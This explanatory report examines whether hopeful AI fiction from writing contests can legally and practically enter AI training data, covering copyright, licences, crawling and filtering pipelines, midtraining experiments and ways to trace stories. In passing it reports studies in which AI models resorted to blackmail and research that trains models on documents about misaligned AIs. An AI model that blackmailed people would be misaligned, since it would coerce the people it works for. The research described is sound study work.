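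The Anthropic settlement covered only books with registered copyrights. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) explains that this excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded. One class member has appealed, partly over this exclusion. American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue over it. If they register early enough, they can claim between $750 and $150,000 without proving a loss. Few entrants to small online contests are likely to have registered their stories.

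### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company, copy it for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer) unless the author opts out. Authors opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for work posted online the reservation should be machine-readable. They can't opt out of a separate rule that allows mining for scientific research by universities and similar bodies.

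Some copyright owners deny that lawmakers meant Article 4 to cover generative AI. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 implies that it does by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under Article 4. An author who wants models to learn from a story therefore only has to post it, as long as the website hasn't opted out on everyone's behalf.

### One story, four sets of terms

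Suppose someone wins a contest with a 5,000-word story about a kind AI, and the contest lets the author keep all the rights. The table shows when a developer with a lawfully obtained copy could train on the story.

| Terms the author chooses | US, if training is fair use | US, if it is not | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rights reserved | Yes | Only with permission | Yes, unless there is a valid opt-out |
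| Creative Commons Attribution | Yes | Yes, with credit when sharing the text | Yes, with credit when sharing the text |
| CC0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Aligned" training only | Yes, for any model | Only for an "aligned" model | Yes, unless the notice counts as an opt-out |

If the author reserves all rights, a cautious American developer would have to ask permission. A 5,000-word story is worth about $400 at the professional rate of eight cents a word, and finding the author and agreeing a contract could easily cost more. Matching the amount of text in Anthropic's first set of stories would take 2,100 stories of this length, each needing its own permission, so most developers would probably use other text.

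The Creative Commons Attribution licence lets people copy and adapt the story, even commercially, if they credit the author when they share it. A developer who trains a model privately isn't sharing the story, and one who publishes the training data can give credit in a list of names and links. It is less clear what credit the developer owes if the finished model reproduces part of the story. Lawyers also disagree about whether a model is itself an adaptation of its training text. These questions could put off a developer who has plenty of other text.

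CC0 avoids all these problems because it sets no conditions, but the author gives up more. Anyone could sell the story, film it, or publish a version in which the AI kills everyone, and the author couldn't withdraw the dedication. It would also rule out a sale to PodCastle, whose contract requires authors to guarantee that the story is unpublished and not in the public domain.

### Could anyone enforce an "aligned only" licence?

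Dearnaley's second option lets an author keep the film and publishing rights while allowing some training. Courts can enforce restrictions in free public licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that somebody who ignored the conditions of a free software licence could be liable for copyright infringement. The author of a story would still face several problems.

The permission doesn't define "aligned". If the word refers to the developer's aim, nearly every large AI company would qualify, because they all say they want their models to behave well. If it refers to the result, developers couldn't know before training whether they had permission, and a judge would have to decide whether the model was aligned enough. For example, Anthropic's model still chose blackmail in 19% of tests after training on stories and documents about its constitution.

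The wording could also exclude people Dearnaley would want to help. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to behave badly in order to study it, as Tice and colleagues did with their documents about misaligned AIs. If a researcher added hopeful stories to such a model's training data to see whether they counteracted the bad examples, that would arguably break the licence.

Even a clear breach might not be worth a lawsuit. The author would have to show that the developer had used the story, which is hard to do from a finished model. An American author who hadn't registered the copyright early could claim only actual losses and any profits the developer made from the infringement. Both are likely to be tiny for one story among millions of documents, especially if the author had offered it to other developers for free. And if training is fair use, the developer doesn't need the licence and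 can ignore its limits.

An organiser could avoid the fair use problem with a contract. CaML's conditions during the embargo worked much like this. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so it offers little protection once someone posts a copy elsewhere. The "aligned" restriction would mainly discourage careful developers, who are the most likely to read it. An author who wants to keep the film rights would do better to permit all AI training and reserve everything else.

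### Stories that may have no owner

These choices depend on the author having a copyright to license. The person who entered "The Uncertainty Log" may have very little copyright in it, because Claude wrote almost all of the story. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office had concluded in a report that January that prompts alone, even detailed ones, generally don't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author. A person can still own the copyright in passages they wrote, creative changes they made to the machine's text, or their original selection and arrangement of it.

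On that view, "targeted prompting" would not make the entrant the legal author of the goat farm story. Coming up with the idea of an AI that logs its doubts wouldn't either, since copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. If the entrant rewrote some paragraphs, copyright might cover those changes. A visitor who typed one sentence into the competition's generator would have an even weaker claim.

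Contest rules can't give entrants copyright that the law doesn't. Under In Silico Awards' *Draft rules preview*, entrants to a prize that accepts AI-assisted fiction "retain copyright", but they can retain only what they already had. This matters to magazines because they buy rights from authors. Seize The Press's contract requires authors to guarantee that no part of a story came from AI, and to repay the fee if they break that promise.

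An entrant who releases a mostly machine-written story under CC0 may therefore have no copyright to give up. Using CC0 is still worthwhile, because whether copyright exists varies by country and by story. Britain's 1988 copyright act, for example, provided for copyright in computer-generated works without a human author and gave it to whoever made the arrangements necessary to create them. CC0 covers whatever rights the entrant may have anywhere. CaML can also use it to give up any rights of its own in the collection, such as the European right that protects substantial investment in a database.

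CC0 can't remove other people's rights. If a model copied a passage from a novel, the novelist could still object, and the person who applies CC0 doesn't guarantee that the text is free of copied passages. The risk is probably greater for Silverbook's novels, because they reuse existing plots. Copyright doesn't protect a bare plot idea, but a retelling that closely followed the characters and events of a recent book might infringe.

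AI companies also commonly forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model. This restriction is part of the customer's contract, so releasing a story under CC0 doesn't remove it. A rival developer who later downloaded the story from a public dataset would normally not be a party to that contract, but its lawyers might still prefer stories that contain no such output.

An "aligned only" licence or a requirement to credit the author would do almost nothing for a story without copyright, because there is nothing to license. People have much more control over stories they write themselves, so a developer needs clearer permission to use those. A contest sponsor can get that permission most easily on the entry form, because most of the text comes from losing entrants, who would otherwise keep the rights to it.

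## Do the stories reach developers' training sets?

A licence lets a developer train on a story but doesn't bring it to the developer's attention. Someone who says a story is "in the training data" could mean that the text was available, that a crawler or a person collected it, that the developer kept it after filtering, or that it changed the model. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A contest organiser can usually show only that the stories were available.

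### From a web page to a corpus

The organisers of Hyperstition for Animals expected AI companies to find its essays on the open web. Commercial developers don't publish enough detail for anyone to check how often that happens. Researchers did document each step of building DCLM (DataComp for Language Models), an open corpus released in 2024. Tice and colleagues trained their models mainly on this corpus.

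DCLM starts from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages and lets anyone download them. Each crawl covers only part of the web, a few billion pages, and favours sites that many others link to. The crawler might take a long time to reach a story on an obscure site, and it can save the page only if it is still online. The Pew Research Center reported in 2024 that a quarter of the pages that had existed at some point in the previous decade were gone. Common Crawl keeps the copies it has saved even after the original pages disappear.

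The website also has to allow the crawler. Most sites have a file called robots.txt, which lists the crawlers that may visit and the pages they may read. Crawlers can ignore it, but the large developers generally say that theirs obey it. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document describing the model and its safety tests, that its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows these instructions. The crawler also avoids pages that require a password, a sign-in or a CAPTCHA, a test that the visitor is human.

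A site's owner writes its robots.txt, so an author who posts on somebody else's site may have their work hidden from crawlers without knowing it. Individual pages can carry instructions too. In October 2026 the novelist Charlie Jane Anders published *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, an interview with fellow science fiction writer Ted Chiang about how to write fictional AI. Anyone can read the page, but its code has tags instructing more than thirty named crawlers, including ClaudeBot, OpenAI's GPTBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, not to index it. These tags may not keep the interview out of every corpus, because a crawler has to fetch the page before it can read them and Anthropic's promise mentions only robots.txt. Even so, the interview is an example of public writing about fictional AI that is off limits to a developer that respects its author's wishes.

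After Common Crawl saves a page's code, including its menus and advertisements, software tries to extract the main text. This works well on a plain page of prose, but it gets nothing from a story that appears only after the browser runs a script, because Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. It can extract at most the description of a film or podcast, so most entries to the Future Vision XPRIZE would reach a text corpus, if at all, as a title and a few lines.

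Simple rules about language, length and repetition remove much of what is left. DeepMind's 2021 rules for its Gopher model rejected any page with fewer than 50 words or more than 100,000, and many later corpora reused them. Silverbook's AI-written novels average about 126,000 words, so the length rule would probably remove many of them if a site put each novel on a single page.

Deduplication software then removes pages and paragraphs that match others in the corpus. Posting a story on ten sites gives it ten chances of being collected, but usually only one copy stays in the corpus. Deduplication would also remove the repeats of a paragraph that one user submitted to Hyperstition for Good at least nine times.

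DCLM's last step is a quality filter, a small program that scores each page by how closely it resembles good examples. The examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM kept the top 10% of pages. Fiction doesn't look much like either kind of example. The worldbuilding entries of 2022 might do better than ordinary stories, because each included fourteen written answers to set questions. Such a filter could easily keep a team's explanation of its world and discard its stories.

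DCLM reduced about 200 billion pages to about 3 billion, or 1.5%. Since the quality filter kept a tenth of the pages that reached it, the earlier steps must have kept roughly 15%. If each of the 144 worldbuilding entries had one page and passed at the overall rate, about two would remain. That estimate is probably too low, because the earlier steps mostly remove foreign-language pages, junk and duplicates, and should keep original English prose. If the quality filter were the only step that removed entries, about 14 would remain. Nobody appears to have published a pass rate for short stories, so the true figure could be well outside this range.

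DCLM contains only pages from before 2023. Nearly all the hopeful AI fiction that people have requested as training data came later, so the worlds from the 2022 contest are almost the only ones it could include. Newer corpora could contain the rest, but their filters can be just as strict. FineWeb-Edu, another open corpus from 2024, kept only the 8% of its source text that a classifier rated most educational.

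A developer worried about self-fulfilling misalignment might add its own filter. A blocklist like the one Tice and colleagues used would remove a story about a kind AI along with news and warnings about AI, but not a story about a kind angel. If developers start filtering this way, writers who post hopeful stories on the open web will lose most of their influence, and the stories will need to reach training sets by another route.

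### Datasets that a developer has to choose

An organiser can publish stories as a dataset, which avoids extraction and most of the filtering. A developer still has to find the dataset and decide to use it.

CaML released the six winners of Hyperstition for Good on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and data. Anyone can see the page that describes the dataset, but opening the files requires logging in, sharing contact details and accepting conditions. An ordinary crawler doesn't do these things, so it would save the description without the stories. ClaudeBot is not supposed to go past a sign-in page at all. A writer can still post a story elsewhere, as happened with "The Uncertainty Log".

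In June 2026 the page showed 21 downloads in the previous month. Some of these may have been the organisers' own, and the counter doesn't show whether a download was made by a person or a program. But one download by an AI developer could be enough to get the stories into a training set. Users have to share their contact details, so CaML can see who asked for access, which it couldn't do with an open web page. It does not appear to have said whether any of them worked for an AI company.

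The embargo on the winning stories ended on 1 June, just after the May 2026 knowledge cutoff that Anthropic gives for Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI has already trained models on a public set of stories and other documents about AI. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes the experiment, which used the synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues had released. OpenAI started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about well-behaved AIs and another copy on the same number about badly behaved ones. A third copy got neither set. All three then had the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

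One of the documents pitches a film called "The Watcher Within", in which an AI monitor named Astra checks code proposed by another AI, Quill, and has to choose between deception and honesty.

On the questions that came with the dataset, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad ones did worst. On more realistic tests, the difference mostly disappeared. Both copies did at least as well in conversation as the one with no extra documents, and the three were about equal on average on tasks where the model acts as an agent. The good examples helped more on a blackmail test, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing.

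OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model, whichever way the AIs in them behaved. It also says 340 million tokens may have been too few, and it left out safety training to make the documents' effect easier to see. The result is still a serious warning, because a developer collected this text and kept it for training, yet it had little lasting effect outside situations like the ones it described.

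Organisers can learn from OpenAI's choice of dataset. The documents came in matched good and bad sets, with test questions and published results from a smaller model, so a research team could run a controlled experiment with little preparation. Six prize-winning stories without a matched set or results offer a researcher much less to work with. Personal contact may also have helped, since OpenAI thanks Kyle O'Brien, who worked on the original study, for discussions and comments.

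### Approaches to the laboratories

When Aaron Silverbook announced his five thousand novels, he wrote that "some lab folks" were already experimenting with them to see if they could quickly disprove the hyperstition hypothesis. He didn't name the people or their employers. If he is right, somebody at a laboratory had collected the novels, but that doesn't mean the laboratory used them to train a product.

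His work with Geodesic Research, a group that studies how pretraining affects alignment, is much better documented. Geodesic planned to train a model on his next collection, the stories about angelic helpers. The helpers needed a name with no existing associations, and the first choice was the symbol "⟐". A commenter on Silverbook's announcement pointed out that "spiralists", an online subculture centred on mystical conversations with chatbots, already used it a lot. Somebody from Geodesic replied that the symbol was only a placeholder, which the group would replace with a new token added to the model's vocabulary that had never appeared in pretraining. After readers suggested other symbols, the team settled on the string "XXF".

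The exchange shows the main advantage of dealing directly with a developer, which is that the people who would train the model could correct the text before anyone paid to generate it. Geodesic then carried out its plan. For *Alignment Pretraining*, its researchers and others trained models on both the novels and the angel stories. So Silverbook's fiction certainly reached a training set, but the set belonged to a research group rather than a company that sells a chatbot.

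The organisers of Hyperstition for Good promised to offer their stories to AI companies as midtraining data, and CaML says it has many contacts at those companies. Neither the organisers nor any company appears to have announced that an offer was accepted or refused. OpenAI also chose midtraining when testing its own documents, because changes at that stage are easier to try safely than changes to pretraining, which makes developers more likely to adopt them.

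An offer still has to be worth the developer's time. Someone at the company would have to check the stories for copied passages, unwanted messages and legal problems. That effort makes sense for a large collection with supporting evidence. For a few thousand words, checking would probably take more effort than writing replacements with a language model.

### What developers say they use

At least one large developer, Anthropic, trains its models with methods that include fiction about AIs that behave admirably. Kutasov and colleagues write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Anthropic applied the paper's techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. The paper doesn't list which documents went into which model, so it doesn't establish that any particular Claude was trained on the 12,000 stories from its experiments. But it is the clearest public statement by a developer that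 it trains its models on hopeful AI fiction.

Anthropic used a language model to write that fiction, so it didn't need a contest, a licence from an author or a web crawler, and it could generate more stories whenever it changed the brief. Any other developer can follow the same published method. An outside organiser therefore has to offer something a company can't easily generate itself, such as unusual ideas or evidence that its stories work better.

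The stories' effect on finished models is harder to isolate. In their shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas closely resembling the test, which could explain their results. Later models didn't get that training, so stories are more likely to have contributed to their scores, but Anthropic had also added documents about the constitution, better example conversations and more varied reinforcement learning.

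The system card for Claude Opus 5 is much vaguer. It names only broad sources: publicly available web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. This short account doesn't mention fiction, although the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* would count as synthetic data, and a donated collection would presumably count as a public or private dataset. The card also describes paid workers who help improve the models, but it lists their jobs as comparing answers, evaluating safety and trying to make the model misbehave, and doesn't mention writing stories.

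No developer appears to have said that it trained a product on hopeful AI fiction that people wrote for that purpose. The table lists the public evidence on each collection.

| Collection | Who or what wrote it | Available to developers | Collected | Kept for training | Changed a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Hyperstition for Good winners | At least one mostly by Claude | Yes, after login | 21 downloads in a month, by unknown users | No public evidence | Unknown |
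| Silverbook's novels | Language models | Yes | By Geodesic and, he says, by laboratory staff | In a research model | Little or no benefit |
| Documents from Tice and colleagues | Language models | Yes | By OpenAI | In research and test models | Strongly in a small model, little in OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's stories | Language models | Made by the developer | Not needed | In experiments, and the method in products | Yes, in experiments |

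### How an outsider could check

To check whether "Core Central", which shared second place in the 2022 worldbuilding contest, has reached a training set, someone could search the set for a phrase from the summary that CSER posted on 30 June 2022: "Underground in unclaimed Marie Byrd Land, Antarctica, lies the largest supercomputer ever built". Marie Byrd Land is a real place, so a search for its name alone would mostly find pages about geography. The full thirteen-word phrase is very unlikely to occur anywhere except in this text or a copy of it.

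The page is publicly available. To find out whether Common Crawl collected it, the investigator would look up its web address in Common Crawl's public index, starting with the crawls from the second half of 2022. A match would prove that Common Crawl saved the page, but not that any particular developer used it.

The next step is to search a finished corpus for the phrase about the supercomputer. Infini-gram, a free search engine for training text, counts exact phrases across trillions of tokens, and one version covers DCLM. A match would prove that the sentence passed every filter. Finding no match would be weaker evidence, because extraction might have changed a comma or split the line, so the investigator should try several sentences. These should include lines from the team's two short stories, because the supercomputer phrase comes from a summary and finding it would not show whether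 any of the fiction got through. Nobody appears to have published a search like this for any contest entry.

Stories can be traced further with an open model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models, and most of the pretraining text for OLMo 2 came from DCLM. If a sentence from a story is in that published data, the model almost certainly trained on it. The institute's OLMoTrace tool starts with text an OLMo model has written and finds passages in the training data that match it word for word. This is useful for explaining a suspicious sentence, but it can't find a story that the model never quotes.

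The training data for commercial models such as Claude and GPT isn't public, so an outsider has to test the models themselves. One good test is to ask what the fictional Preservation and Alignment Organisation calls its staff, because a model that had never seen the story would be very unlikely to guess "Alignment Corroboration Officers". Asking a model to complete the sentence that starts "Underground in unclaimed" is a weaker test, because Marie Byrd Land is the best-known unclaimed part of Antarctica and a model could guess it without having seen the story. Web search must be off during either test, because chatbots can fetch pages they were never trained on.

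A correct answer would show that the model had learned from some text about that world, though perhaps from a news item rather than the entry. A wrong answer would show very little, because models mostly memorise text they have seen many times, though larger models memorise more. A story that appeared once among trillions of tokens could have changed the model slightly even if the model can't recite a sentence of it.

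Researchers have looked for subtler traces with "membership inference", which measures how surprised a model is by a text. If the text has *n* tokens and *p* is the probability that the model gave to each one after reading those before it, then

average surprise = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

A model should predict text more easily if it has trained on it. But a predictable story is easy to predict even if it is new to the model, so it is hard to know how well a model would predict a story without having trained on it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several versions of this method on open models whose training data they knew. In most settings, it barely beat guessing. Large models train on each text only once or twice, so it leaves little trace.

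Short texts make this harder. The Future of Life Institute limited each day-in-the-life story to 1,000 words, or about 1,300 tokens, which gives the investigator few measurements to average. Companies also rarely reveal the probabilities their models assign to text a user supplies, so an outsider usually can't calculate the score.

An author could prepare for the test by planting a marker, a string of words or characters that occurs nowhere else. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, hid such strings in documents and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. When a 100-token string appeared 1,000 times, the test ranked it above an unplanted one only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That much hidden text would be about 75 times as long as a 1,000-word story. Deduplication would probably remove most of it, and a quality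 filter might reject the page.

Using a marker to track a hopeful story might also get the story excluded from training. Researchers who write tests for AI often add a standard "canary" string so that developers can recognise the tests and leave them out, and a story with the same kind of marker might be left out too.

An invented name is a less intrusive marker because it belongs in the fiction. Silverbook's helpers are called XXF in about 40,000 stories. If a model with no web access described an XXF as a kind companion who turns up in ancient Egypt and Song Dynasty China, that would be decent evidence that its developer had trained it on the collection. A model would be much less likely to recall an invented name from a single story. Organisers who want to trace a whole contest could give entrants a shared invented word, though this would make the stories somewhat less varied.

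None of these methods can show that a particular story changed a closed model's behaviour. Only the developer could test that, by training one copy of the model with the story and one without, and the difference from a single story would almost certainly be too small to measure.

Disclosure rules make it a little easier to check whether the stories reach training sets. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers to publish a summary of the training content for new general-purpose models. The European Commission's template asks large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of text taken. A big forum could appear on the list, but a contest's own website, with a few dozen stories, would probably be too small.
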